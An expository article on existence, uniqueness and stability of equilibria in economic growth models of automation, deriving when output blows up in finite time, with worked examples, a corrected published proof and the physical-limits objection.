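# Existence and stability of equilibria in growth models of rapid automation

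## What an equilibrium is in a growth model, and how automation enters it

Growth theory studies how an economy's output per person changes over decades. Its models are short systems of equations. One equation gives the output produced from capital and labour, another gives the split of that output between consumption and investment, and in some models a third describes how research adds to knowledge. Economists now use these models to study what happens when machines take over people's work. In some versions, growth settles at a higher rate. In others, the growth rate keeps rising, which is called "explosive growth" here (some authors reserve the phrase for growth above 30% a year). In a few, output reaches infinity at a finite date.

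In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers the extreme case, in which machines can perform every human task more cheaply than people can. Recent models of this and less extreme cases differ considerably, though most of the tools for comparing them are decades old. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists several of these models, including Trammell and Korinek's work on how extensive automation changes the growth regime and Davidson's on the demanding conditions under which automating AI research produces explosive growth.

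### The Solow model

Robert Solow and Trevor Swan each published the basic model in 1956. An economy makes output Y from capital K (machines, buildings, computers) and labour L. Households save a constant share s of their income, and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year. Writing K̇ for the change in K per unit of time,

K̇ = sY − δK.

If doubling both inputs doubles output and the workforce is constant, then output per worker depends only on capital per worker, k, through some function f(k), and k̇ = s·f(k) − δk.

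The model's main result comes from diminishing returns. With a fixed number of workers, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. Saving therefore rises less than proportionally with capital, while depreciation rises proportionally. Suppose output per worker is f(k) = k^(1/3), the saving rate is 20% and depreciation is 5% a year. At one unit of capital per worker, output is 1, saving is 0.20 and depreciation is 0.05, so capital grows by 15% a year. At four units it grows by only 2.9%. At eight units output is 2, saving and depreciation both equal 0.40, and growth stops. An economy that began with 27 units would save 0.60 and lose 1.35, so its capital would shrink towards eight.

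The resting point k = 8 is a steady state, where the model's variables no longer change. Doubling the saving rate to 40% raises steady-state capital to about 22.6 units and output from 2 to 2.83, after which growth stops again. Solow and Swan showed that saving alone cannot keep income per person growing forever (Reed College coursebook chapter, 2019).

Acemoglu (2024) proves in his MIT lectures, *14.452 Economic Growth*, that this steady state exists and is the only one. In a steady state, output per unit of capital, f(k)/k, must equal δ/s. The proof assumes that the output added by an extra unit of capital grows without limit as capital becomes scarce and falls toward zero as capital becomes plentiful (the Inada conditions). Output per unit of capital then falls continuously from infinity to zero as capital increases, so it must cross δ/s somewhere. It falls the whole way because wages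 are positive, so it crosses only once. Without those assumptions, an economy may have several steady states with positive capital, or none. Automation models weaken the assumption that extra capital adds almost nothing when capital is plentiful.

The model so far produces no lasting growth, but it does if technology raises the effectiveness of each worker at a rate g. Capital per *effective* worker then settles at a constant level, while output, capital and consumption all grow at g. Economists call a path on which those three quantities grow at constant rates a balanced growth path. It is a steady state when the variables are measured per effective worker. Hirofumi Uzawa proved that such a path requires technical progress that acts like an increase in labour.

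### Households that choose their saving

A fixed saving rate is a doubtful rule of thumb for models of rapid automation. If automation raised the return on capital tenfold, people might well stop saving 20% of their income. The Ramsey model, which Frank Ramsey began in 1928 and David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans completed in the 1960s, lets households choose how much to save.

A household in this model values consumption at every future date, but discounts it at a rate ρ, which measures its impatience. The value of an extra unit of consumption falls as consumption rises. When consumption is 1% higher, an extra unit is worth θ% less.

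Consider a household that gives up one unit of consumption today, invests it at a net return r, and consumes the proceeds a moment later. If its plan is already the best available, this small change must leave it no better or worse off. So the value of extra consumption must fall over time at exactly the rate r − ρ, the reward for waiting minus the dislike of waiting. When consumption grows at rate g, that value falls at θg. Setting the two equal gives the consumption rule:

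g = (r − ρ)/θ.

With a return of 5%, impatience of 1% and θ = 2, consumption grows by 2% a year. A household with a higher θ is less willing to consume less now to consume more later, so its consumption path is flatter.

With this household, the model has a full competitive equilibrium, meaning paths of prices and quantities at which households and firms each do the best they can and all markets clear at every date. Acemoglu (2016), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, from an earlier year of the MIT course, writes it as four paths, for consumption, capital, the wage w and the rental price of capital R. Firms hire each input until its price equals what the last unit adds to output, so R = f′(k), where f′(k) is the extra output from one more unit of capital, and the wage is the remainder, w = f(k) − k·f′(k). The household earns r = R − δ on its wealth, which equals the capital stock, and chooses its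 consumption given these prices.

In growth theory, "equilibrium" describes an economy's whole path rather than a point of rest, the usual meaning in physics, so an economy can be in equilibrium while its capital stock doubles every decade. Economists also use the term for paths in the Solow model, where firms optimise and markets clear but households save a fixed share of their income. This is a weaker notion because households do not optimise, and a result proved with a fixed saving rate may not hold once they choose how much to save.

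The consumption rule fixes how fast consumption grows and leaves open where it starts. The household needs a further condition, and the transversality condition supplies it: the discounted value of wealth left at the end of the horizon must be zero. In symbols, with a constant population and a constant return, e^(−rt)·K(t) must go to zero as t goes to infinity. A household that violated it would pile up wealth and never spend it, so it could have consumed more. (A companion rule, the no-Ponzi condition, stops the household from borrowing forever to repay old debts.) On a balanced growth path capital grows at g, so the condition reduces to r > g. The consumption rule makes r equal to ρ + θg, and the requirement becomes

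ρ > (1 − θ)g.

If θ is at least one, this condition holds for any positive rate of impatience ρ and any positive growth rate. If θ is 0.5 and ρ is 2%, it holds only when growth is below 4% a year.

Together the two conditions allow only one starting level of consumption. If the household starts by consuming too much, it uses up the capital stock in finite time. If it starts by consuming too little, capital accumulates while consumption dwindles, and the transversality condition fails. The one level in between puts the household on the saddle path, the only path that leads to the long-run position. In the numerical example above, a household with impatience of 3⅓% a year would end up with the same eight units of capital and the same 20% saving rate as the household with the fixed rule.

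### Automation as a transfer of tasks

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied inventions that reduce the labour a producer needs and increase the capital. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, reduce his model to a few lines. Many tasks combine to make output, each with a weight, and the weights add up to one:

Y = A · X₁^α₁ · X₂^α₂ · … · Xₙ^αₙ.

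Here A is productivity. A worker produces one unit of any task. Once someone has invented a machine for a task, a unit of capital can also produce one unit of that task.

Suppose there are four tasks of equal weight and machines can do one of them. All the capital goes to that task and the workers spread themselves evenly over the other three, so output is A·K^(1/4)·(L/3)^(3/4). Now a machine appears for a second task. Capital and labour each cover two tasks, and output becomes A·(K/2)^(1/2)·(L/2)^(1/2). Capital's exponent has risen from a quarter to a half. In general, leaving out a constant,

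Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α),

where α is the automated share of tasks. Under competition α is also capital's share of national income. Automation in this model therefore changes the shape of the production function, which ordinary technical progress leaves alone.

When a machine can do a task, firms use it only if the wage exceeds the rental price of capital, because one unit of capital replaces one unit of labour. Since R = αY/K and w = (1 − α)Y/L, this requires K/α > L/(1 − α), which means that capital must be more plentiful per automated task than labour is per remaining task. Automating one more task raises output under the same condition. Zeira accordingly found that only countries with high productivity adopt such machines, and that adoption widens the gaps between countries.

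A higher α also speeds up long-run growth. On a balanced growth path, capital grows as fast as output. If productivity grows at 1% a year, output growth equals 1% plus α times output growth, so it is 1%/(1 − α). The multiplier arises because higher productivity raises output, part of the extra output becomes capital, and that capital raises output again, with each round adding α times the previous one. The table keeps the earlier saving rate of 20% and depreciation of 5%, with A starting at 1.

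| Automated share α | Output per worker in the long run, constant productivity | Long-run growth, productivity rising 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 262,144 | 10% |
| 1 | no limit; grows 15% a year | no constant rate; starts at 16% and rises |

At α = 1 machines do everything and the production function is Y = AK, which gives the AK model its name. An extra unit of capital yields A however much capital there already is. Because returns to capital no longer diminish, there is no steady state, and capital grows at the rate sA − δ forever, even without technical progress. If A also rises, the growth rate rises too, and growth is explosive in the sense used here, though output stays finite at every date.

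When households choose their saving, the return in the AK model is r = A − δ, and the consumption rule gives growth of (A − δ − ρ)/θ. Acemoglu (2022), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, shows that under a condition on the parameters this equilibrium is unique and the economy grows at that rate from the start. For example, if a unit of capital yields 0.11 units of output a year (A), depreciation (δ) is 5%, impatience (ρ) is 2% and θ = 2, the return is 6% and growth is 2%.

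Acemoglu calls the AK model a knife-edge case, meaning that its result holds only if a parameter takes one exact value. The criticism has less force in the task model, where α = 1 is the natural end of automation, when no tasks remain for people, though the economy still has to reach that point. At α = 0.9 a steady state still exists, but the economy would take a very long time to approach it. Capital starts out growing at 15% a year, as in the AK model, and still grows at 5% a year after a thousandfold increase. For practical purposes the two cases may look alike for generations, even though they differ in the long run.

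Growth and capital's share of income were both fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century, although the model implies that two centuries of automation should have raised them. To explain this, Acemoglu and Restrepo have suggested that people invent new tasks for labour about as fast as machines take over the old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead change how tasks combine in the model.

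### How easily one task replaces another

The formula K^α·L^(1−α) contains a hidden assumption about substitution. The elasticity of substitution, e, measures how easily one input or task replaces another. It is the percentage by which buyers shift the ratio in which they use two inputs when the relative price changes by 1%. The formula above has e = 1, so spending on each task stays a constant share of the total however cheap the task becomes. The version for other values is

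Y = A·[α^(1/e)·K^((e−1)/e) + (1 − α)^(1/e)·L^((e−1)/e)]^(e/(e−1)).

Suppose machines do half the tasks, and capital, initially equal to labour, grows a hundredfold. If e, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1, output rises tenfold. If e is 2, output rises about thirtyfold. If e is 0.5, output slightly less than doubles, and no amount of extra capital would push it past double, because the work that only people can do limits output. Economists call tasks gross complements when e is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one.

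Aghion and colleagues work mainly with e below one, while other current models assume e above one. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, add a third input, artificial labour, which does the tasks of workers but can be expanded by its owners through investment, as capital can. They restrict the parameters so that human and artificial labour are gross substitutes. The task framework allows either choice, so the value of e has to come from evidence about actual tasks, and much of what a model predicts depends on it.

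Capital and artificial labour, unlike human labour, are accumulable factors, which means they can be increased by investing output or research in them. Automation therefore shifts production towards factors that can grow along with the economy.

### The production of ideas

Knowledge is the other factor that accumulates. Let A now stand for the stock of ideas and write output as Y = A^σ·K^α·L^(1−α), so that 1% more ideas yields σ% more output. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, which is not true of a machine. Doubling capital and labour is therefore enough to double output, and doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it.

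In the standard formulation, S researchers add to the stock according to

Ȧ = A^φ·S.

The parameter φ measures how past ideas affect the production of new ones. When φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and when it is negative, new discoveries get harder because the easy ones have already been made. Dividing the flow of new ideas by the existing stock A gives a growth rate of S/A^(1−φ). If φ is below one, growth slows as A rises unless the number of researchers, S, also rises. Steady growth then requires a growing research force, and ideas grow at the growth rate of S divided by (1 − φ). With researchers increasing by 2% a year, φ = −1 gives 1% growth in ideas and φ = 0.5 gives 4%. At φ = 1, a constant number of researchers sustains constant growth, and when φ is above one, growth accelerates even if the number of researchers stays constant.

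Machines can also take over research tasks. If β is the automated share of these tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, the equation becomes Ȧ = A^φ·K^β·S^(1−β). Output now adds to capital, capital contributes to research, and the resulting ideas raise output. This loop makes much faster growth possible than automating production alone.

Ideas also complicate competitive equilibrium. When doubling capital and labour doubles output, wages and rents use up all of a firm's revenue, leaving nothing to pay for research. One solution, from Paul Romer in 1986, is to treat knowledge as a by-product of investment that every firm takes as given. In Acemoglu's treatment of that model, an equilibrium exists for suitable parameters, but the economy grows more slowly than households would like because firms earn nothing from the knowledge they spread to others.

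### Path, equilibrium, uniqueness, stability

A statement such as "full automation leads to explosive growth" may answer any of four questions, and authors often run them together.

A path exists if, given a starting point and a saving rule, the equations yield a finite level of output at every future date. The Solow and AK models always have such a path, but some models with automated research don't, because their output becomes infinite at a finite date. Aghion and colleagues assume a constant investment rate throughout, so their results on growth explosions are about paths under a given saving rule.

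**Does an equilibrium exist?** A model can have a steady growth path when the saving rate is fixed but no equilibrium when households choose how much to save. This happens in the AK example with its 6% return if θ is lowered from 2 to 0.5. A household that saved 80% of its income by rule would see steady growth of 3.8% a year. A household free to choose would want its consumption to grow by 8% a year, but capital can grow by at most 6% a year, even if households consume nothing. No feasible plan satisfies the consumption rule, so the model has no equilibrium.

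General theorems on the existence of equilibrium are of limited help in growth models. Acemoglu notes that existence is straightforward to prove for an economy with finitely many goods and standard convexity assumptions, which rule out increasing returns. But consumption at each date counts as a separate good, so a model with an endless horizon has infinitely many goods, and the proof becomes harder. Economists often avoid this difficulty by finding the best allocation for a representative household and then the prices that support it. That method also needs convexity, which fails when ideas create increasing returns.

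If two paths from the same starting point both satisfy every equilibrium condition, the equilibrium is not unique, and the model cannot predict which path people will follow. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a model of AI automation in which income from assets feeds back into demand for a good in fixed supply, relies on classical theorems for existence and argues separately that the equilibrium price is unique. A model can have several steady states and still have only one equilibrium path from each starting point. For example, a Solow economy with an S-shaped production function may have one steady state with low income and another with high income, but its initial capital stock determines which one it reaches.

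**Is it stable?** An economy may have a steady state and never come near it. The Solow model has one at zero capital if production is impossible without machines, but a single machine is enough to start the economy growing away from it. The steady state at eight units is stable. After a small disturbance the gap closes by about 3.3% a year, so half of it remains after roughly twenty years. The speed of return is (1 − α)δ, so automation slows it by raising α. At α = 0.9, half the gap would remain after about 140 years. In the Ramsey model, stability also depends on what people expect. After a shock, the economy returns to its steady state only if households immediately jump to the consumption level on the saddle path, and to find that level they must foresee all future wages and returns on capital.

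## When output reaches infinity at a finite date

Automation could speed up an economy in several ways. It might raise output once and leave the growth rate unchanged, as a higher saving rate does in the Solow model. It might raise the growth rate to a new constant, as in the task model when the share of tasks done by machines rises from a third to half. The growth rate might keep rising forever while output stays finite at every date. In some models, output passes every finite level before a particular date, which economists call finite-time blow-up, or a singularity.

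Aghion and colleagues call a growth rate that keeps rising a "Type I" growth explosion and output that becomes infinite at a finite date a "Type II" explosion. Futurists have used "singularity" to mean either. Aghion and colleagues interpret Ray Kurzweil, who puts the singularity near 2045, as predicting Type I and Vernor Vinge as predicting Type II.

The table follows four economies that start with an output of 1, with growth compounding continuously.

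| Year | One-off gain of 50%, then 3% growth | Constant growth of 6% | Growth starts at 3% and itself rises by 3% a year | Growth starts at 3% and rises in proportion to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 33 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 50 | 6.7 | 20.1 | 32.5 | infinite before year 34 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 403 | 194 million | – |

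After ten years, the economy with the one-off gain is ahead, and the two accelerating economies are almost the same size. By year 33, one accelerating economy is eighteen times the size of the other.

In the AK model, where machines do every task, growth keeps rising as long as productivity A does. Aghion and colleagues assume that A improves at a constant percentage rate. *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* (Trammell 2023), a review of their chapter, points out that growth keeps rising under a much weaker assumption. Even if a fixed number of human researchers add ideas ever more slowly in percentage terms, A still rises without limit, and the growth rate of output rises with it.

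### One variable and its blow-up date

The simplest model of blow-up has a single variable x whose growth rate rises with its level:

dx/dt = x^(1+h).

The growth rate is g = x^h, so when x rises by 1%, its growth rate rises by h% (of itself, not by h percentage points). Since x grows at rate g, the growth rate must itself grow at rate h·g, which means dg/dt = h·g². This is easier to read in terms of 1/g, which changes by −(dg/dt)/g² = −h per year. So 1/g falls in a straight line. It starts at 1/g₀, where g₀ is today's growth rate, and reaches zero after

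T = 1/(h·g₀) years.

At that date, both the growth rate and x are infinite. If growth is 3% today, 1/g₀ is 33.3 years, so the blow-up comes in about 33 years if h = 1 and about 333 years if h = 0.1. If h = 0, growth stays at 3% and x is finite at every date.

The full path is x(t) = x₀·(1 − t/T)^(−1/h). For any h, growth passes 30% a year, the threshold some authors use for "explosive" growth, at t = 0.9T. By then x has risen by a factor of 10 if h = 1 and by a factor of 10 billion if h = 0.1.

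Aghion and colleagues obtain the same date for an economy in which ideas alone produce ideas, and they use the same equation for a machine that improves its own intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models of AI research arrive at this equation. Suppose the researchers are programs, so that a 1% gain in software efficiency means 1% more researchers on the same computers. If 1% more researchers produce λ% more ideas, the flow of new ideas is proportional to A^φ·A^λ, and h = φ + λ − 1. Good ideas get harder to find, so φ is well below one and h can easily be negative.

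At h = 1 each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ord traces a version of this to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third takes half a year. Continued this way, infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

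Slowing such a process by a constant factor delays the blow-up but does not prevent it. For example, halving the growth rate at every level of x doubles the wait. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) applies this to a company or government that moves a constant share of its automated researchers from improving AI to other work, such as safety. The share has to rise with capability to prevent the blow-up. At the paper's central parameter values, growth becomes exponential instead if the share rises to 47% when capability is ten times today's and 85% when it is a thousand times today's.

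Critics find this sensitivity to one exponent suspicious. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that forecasts of explosive growth follow trivially from knife-edge conditions, since returns slightly below the threshold lead back to ordinary growth and returns slightly above it send output to infinity. This is true of the long run. But at h = 0.001 and 3% growth, the blow-up is 33,000 years away, and for centuries nobody could tell that economy from one with h = 0. A small change in h makes little difference over any period that ends well before the blow-up date. The knife-edge case is exponential growth, which needs h to be exactly zero, while any positive h leads to blow-up. The criticism works better against forecasts that infer an imminent explosion from a small positive estimate of h.

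### Rising growth without a blow-up

The power x^(1+h) is a convenient choice, and it hides an intermediate case. Suppose more generally that dx/dt = f(x), with f positive. Climbing from x to x + dx takes a time dx/f(x), so the time needed to climb from x₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

T = ∫ dx/f(x), from x₀ to infinity.

If the sum is finite, x reaches infinity at T. For f(x) = x^(1+h), the sum equals 1/(h·x₀^h), which is the formula above because x₀^h is today's growth rate.

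Ord considers f(x) = x·log(x). The growth rate, log(x), rises without limit, but the sum is infinite, so x grows as an exponential of an exponential and is finite at every date. With x·(log x)² the sum is finite again and x blows up. A narrow band of equations therefore gives faster-than-exponential growth without blow-up, and the power family includes none of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers two definitions of an intelligence explosion, self-sustaining acceleration and a finite-time singularity, and finds that the same conditions produce both in its model. Ord's analysis suggests that such a coincidence may come from the choice of power functions.

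Rising growth rates in data also do not show that a blow-up is coming. Ord calculates that if some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date.

### Capital and ideas together

In an economy, faster growth has to pass through several stocks. Aghion and colleagues put two of them, capital K and ideas A, into one model by joining the earlier equations for production, saving and research:

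Y = A^σ·K^α·L^(1−α),

K̇ = sY − δK,

Ȧ = K^β·S^λ·A^φ.

The number of workers L and the number of researchers S are constant, the automated shares α and β lie between zero and one, and φ is below one. Under these conditions, output can reach infinity at a finite date only through feedback between capital and ideas. If the stock of ideas were constant, this would be the Solow model, and capital would converge to a steady state. If capital were constant, the percentage growth rate of ideas would keep falling.

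Two ratios measure the loop. When the stock of ideas is 1% higher, output from the same capital is σ% higher, part of the extra output becomes capital, and capital ends up σ/(1−α)% higher. When capital is 1% higher, research can sustain the same growth rate with a stock of ideas β/(1−φ)% larger. The product is the loop strength:

γ = σβ/((1−α)(1−φ)).

Output reaches infinity at a finite date if γ is above one. If γ equals one, the economy settles at a constant growth rate, and if γ is below one, growth falls toward zero as long as the workforce is constant.

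Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give a quick argument for the threshold that assumes capital stays proportional to output. Then K is proportional to A^(σ/(1−α)), and substituting this into the research equation gives a growth rate of ideas proportional to A^h, with h = σβ/(1−α) − (1−φ). This is the one-variable model again, and h is positive exactly when γ is above one. This threshold is correct, but the argument isn't a proof, because capital does not stay proportional to output near a blow-up.

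Output can reach infinity at a finite date even if machines do only half of all tasks. With α = β = φ = 1/2, this happens if σ is above 1/2. But fully automating research may not be enough. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues which implies that β/(1−φ) would be about 1/3 if machines did all research. With σ = 1, γ then exceeds one only if machines also do more than two thirds of the tasks in production. A second estimate they cite, which corrects for the declining average ability of researchers as the profession grows, raises the ratio to 3/5 and lowers the required share to two fifths. These figures assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one. If tasks are harder to substitute for one another, those left to people may hold growth back.

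As α approaches one, γ grows without limit, so a fully automated economy meets the condition no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell thinks this could have been the chapter's main result and regrets that Aghion and colleagues never quite state it.

*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* had already used physicists' methods to derive a similar condition in 2000. It studied capital and technology that feed each other, and found a blow-up when their exponents in the research equation sum to more than one. In the present notation this condition is φ + β > 1, which is equivalent to γ > 1 when σ = 1 − α, meaning that ideas work by making labour more effective. The paper noted that the two stocks can blow up together even if neither would do so alone.

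### The proof in three steps

The difficulty in proving the result is that K appears in its own equation as K^α, and A in its own as A^φ. A change of variables removes both. Define

k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ).

By the chain rule, the change in k is (1−α)·K^(−α)·K̇. Substituting the capital equation cancels K^α, and the same step in the research equation cancels A^φ. What remains is

k̇ = c₁·a^n − (1−α)δ·k, with n = σ/(1−φ),

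ȧ = c₂·k^m, with m = β/(1−α).

The constants are c₁ = (1−α)·s·L^(1−α) and c₂ = (1−φ)·S^λ. Each variable now drives the other, and the product m·n is γ.

The next step is to set depreciation aside for the moment and divide one equation by the other. This gives dk/da = c₁a^n/(c₂k^m), or k^m dk = (c₁/c₂)·a^n da. Integrating both sides,

k^(m+1)/(m+1) = (c₁/c₂)·a^(n+1)/(n+1) + a constant.

Without depreciation k never falls, so a rises without limit and the constant stops mattering. Eventually k is very nearly proportional to a^((n+1)/(m+1)).

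Putting this into the equation for ȧ leaves a single variable:

ȧ ≈ C·a^η, with η = m(n+1)/(m+1).

Under the one-variable test, a reaches infinity at a finite date if η is above one. That requires mn + m > m + 1, which simplifies to mn > 1, or γ > 1. Capital must become infinite at the same date, because ideas could not become infinite while capital stayed finite. When γ = 1, η = 1 and growth is exponential. When γ is below one, a grows only as a power of time.

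### A worked case: exponents 4, 6 and 7

Take α = β = φ = 1/2 and σ = 1, so that γ = 2. Then k and a are the square roots of capital and ideas, m = 1, n = 2 and η = 3/2. The equation ȧ ≈ C·a^(3/2) is the one-variable model with h = 1/2, so near the blow-up date T, a grows like (T − t)^(−2). Ideas are the square of a and grow like (T − t)^(−4). Since k is proportional to a^(3/2), it grows like (T − t)^(−3), and capital like (T − t)^(−6). Output is A·K^(1/2), which gives the exponent 4 + 3 = 7:

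A ~ (T − t)^(−4), K ~ (T − t)^(−6), Y ~ (T − t)^(−7).

These exponents are consistent with the original equations. Differentiating capital raises its exponent by one, to 7, which matches the exponent of output. Differentiating ideas raises their exponent to 5, which matches the exponent of K^(1/2)·A^(1/2), 3 + 2.

Ideas grow at a rate of 4/(T − t), capital at 6/(T − t) and output at 7/(T − t). An economy on this path whose output grows at 3% a year is therefore 7/0.03, or 233 years, from the blow-up. At 10% growth it has 70 years left, and at 30% it has 23. For output, this two-stock economy behaves like the one-variable model with h = 1/7. The exponents depend on the parameters. As γ falls towards one, they grow without limit, and the blow-up date for a given growth rate today moves further into the future.

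Output grows faster than capital in this case, and the ratio K/Y shrinks in proportion to T − t. The growth rate of ideas rises as A^(1/4). It would rise as A^(1/2) if capital kept pace with output, as the quick argument assumes. That argument is therefore right about whether output reaches infinity at a finite date, but it badly overstates the acceleration. These results take the saving rate s as given and don't address whether households would choose to keep saving as returns rise.

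### The published error and its repair

Aghion and colleagues published a different proof, first in a 2017 working paper and then in a 2019 book chapter, but it was wrong. They multiplied the growth rates of capital and ideas together, assumed that ideas were growing faster than capital, and replaced capital with ideas one term at a time. In the last line, marked "collecting terms", they concluded that the square of the growth rate of ideas exceeds A^(γ−1). Collecting the terms correctly gives A^(σ+α+β+φ−3). In the worked case, this exponent is −1/2, whereas the published one is 1. With a negative exponent, the lower bound shrinks as ideas accumulate, so it can't be used to prove an explosion.

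The faulty line also gave a bound that was too strong to be true. In the worked case capital grows faster than ideas, and the paper stated that the same steps then apply with K in place of A. The bound would then require the growth rate of capital to rise at least as fast as K^(1/2). It rises only as K^(1/6), so the bound fails, although the theorem was still correct.

Philip Trammell found the mistake while reviewing the chapter for The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, and wrote a correct proof. He counted ten errors in the chapter, five of which the authors had already fixed in an online version. None overturned a central conclusion, but he wrote that they made it harder for readers to trust any result they had not checked. Aghion and colleagues thanked both reviewers, said they agreed with all their points, and posted the corrected proof on their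 web pages.

Charles Jones, one of the three authors, was pleased that the correct proof was not trivial, but he suspected that a cleaner one existed and kept the problem as a test for AI models. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro solved it on 13 December 2025. Jones published the answer in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026) and commented that he wished he had thought of it himself in 2017. The change of variables above comes from the model's answer, although the model derived the relation between k and a by differentiating the second equation again, which is a little longer than dividing the two equations. Jones's prompt already contained the definition of γ and the claim that γ > 1 gives a singularity, so the model contributed only the argument.

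### Completing the depreciation step

One step in that argument is only a sketch. The proof drops the depreciation term from the equation for k, and the justification, given in a remark in Jones, is that c₁a^n outweighs depreciation for large enough a. But depreciation is proportional to k, which is also growing, so the justification requires k to grow more slowly than a^n, and the remark doesn't include a proof of this. The gap can be closed in three steps.

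1. **Ideas grow without limit.** Since a never falls, k̇ is at least c₁a₀^n − (1−α)δ·k, where a₀ is the starting value of a. When k is small the first term wins and k rises. So k can never drop below the smaller of its starting value and c₁a₀^n/((1−α)δ). That keeps ȧ above some positive number, and a goes to infinity, whether at a finite date or not.

2. **Capital cannot keep up with a^n.** Depreciation only slows k down. Dividing the two equations as before, now with depreciation included, therefore gives an upper limit: k is at most a constant times a^((n+1)/(m+1)) once a is large. The ratio of k to a^n is then at most a constant times a^((1−mn)/(m+1)). When γ = mn is above one, this exponent is negative, and the ratio goes to zero.

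3. **A slower economy still blows up.** After some date, depreciation takes less than half of c₁a^n. From then on k grows at least as fast as in an economy with no depreciation and with c₁ cut in half. Halving c₁ changes neither m nor n, so that economy blows up, and the original one does so no later.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) uses a similar argument. It first finds a date after which capital must keep rising, then compares the economy with a simpler one without labour and shows that even the simpler one explodes.

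Depreciation postpones the date at which output becomes infinite. Suppose that in the worked case ideas initially grow by 4% a year and gross investment is 6% of the capital stock. Without depreciation, output becomes infinite after 100 years. With depreciation of 5% a year, it takes about 120 years, according to a numerical solution of the equations.

The first step depends on α being below one, which makes scarce capital so productive that investment exceeds depreciation when k is low enough. This need not hold when production is completely automated, because capital then grows at rate sA^σ − δ however scarce it is. If that rate starts out negative and there is too little capital to improve technology in time, the capital wears out and the economy shrinks to nothing. Trammell's statement that full automation leads to blow-up whatever the other parameters therefore holds only if technology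 or capital starts above a minimum level.

### The physical-impossibility objection

No economy can produce infinite output, so a model that predicts it seems to be wrong. Ord notes that even Kurzweil doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

Trammell replies that this misses the point, because economists also use models in which output grows exponentially forever or stays constant forever, and both are presumably impossible too. The classification of growth explosions is a guide to the conditions under which AI should speed growth up, and roughly how dramatically. Ord takes a similar view, and is not sure that anyone in the field expects output to actually become infinite. An exponential curve often describes the start of a process that later levels off, and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date can also describe the start of such a process.

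Ord also points out that these models can reach infinity because they assume feedback takes no time. Infinitely many rounds of improvement must fit into a finite period, so the length of a round has to shrink quickly towards zero. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on add up to infinity. If every round takes at least some minimum time, output cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however much each round achieves.

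One such delay is enough to remove the singularity from the two-stock model. Suppose research can use only machines that are at least a year old. The capital available to researchers over the coming year is then already fixed and finite, and since φ is below one, ideas must be finite at the end of the year. With finite ideas and α below one, capital is finite as well. The same holds for every later year. The delay rules out infinite output, but growth can still accelerate, which is the part of the prediction that Trammell defends. Ord expects something like this for AI research, with growth climbing from a human-speed exponential to a much faster machine-speed one as the rounds shorten, then slowing as the technology approaches its limits.

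Natural resources can also limit growth. Trammell and Korinek put the resource share of income below 5%. They argue that if resources eventually become a bottleneck, growth will begin to slow only once that share has risen enough that the blow-up condition no longer holds. With all production automated and σ = 1, the condition holds as long as the resource share is below β/(1−φ). On the Bloom estimate, resources would have to take a third of all income before the acceleration ended.

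How much growth can accelerate before output reaches physical limits depends on h. In the one-variable model, once x has risen from x₀ to x, its growth rate is (x/x₀)^h times the starting rate. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth's surface. Suppose, crudely, that output could therefore rise at most five-thousandfold. With h = 1, growth that starts at 3% would reach 30% after output had risen tenfold. In the worked case, where h is 1/7 for output, growth would reach only about 10% at the limit, and reaching 30% would take a ten-million-fold rise in output. There would be more room for acceleration if better technology got more output from each unit of energy, and growth could also reach higher rates if automation first raised it well above 3%. But when γ is only modestly above one, output may reach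 physical limits before growth has accelerated much.

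## How several feedback loops combine

The condition γ > 1 covers an economy with two stocks, capital and ideas, and a single loop between them. The AI industry has more stocks and more loops. Better software helps engineers design chips, better chips make it cheaper to search for better software, and sales of AI services pay for research on chips and software. An improvement in one stock can then lead to further improvements in the same stock through several loops at once.

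Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model two feedback loops in an economy with several research sectors. In the technological loop, research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for further research. Ideas get harder to find as research advances, but growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome these diminishing returns.

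### The condition for any number of stocks

The feedback between stocks can be written as a square matrix, whose entry mᵢⱼ is the percentage by which the flow of additions to stock i rises when stock j is 1% larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses the condition from Davidson and colleagues in terms of this matrix: growth accelerates if its largest eigenvalue is above one.

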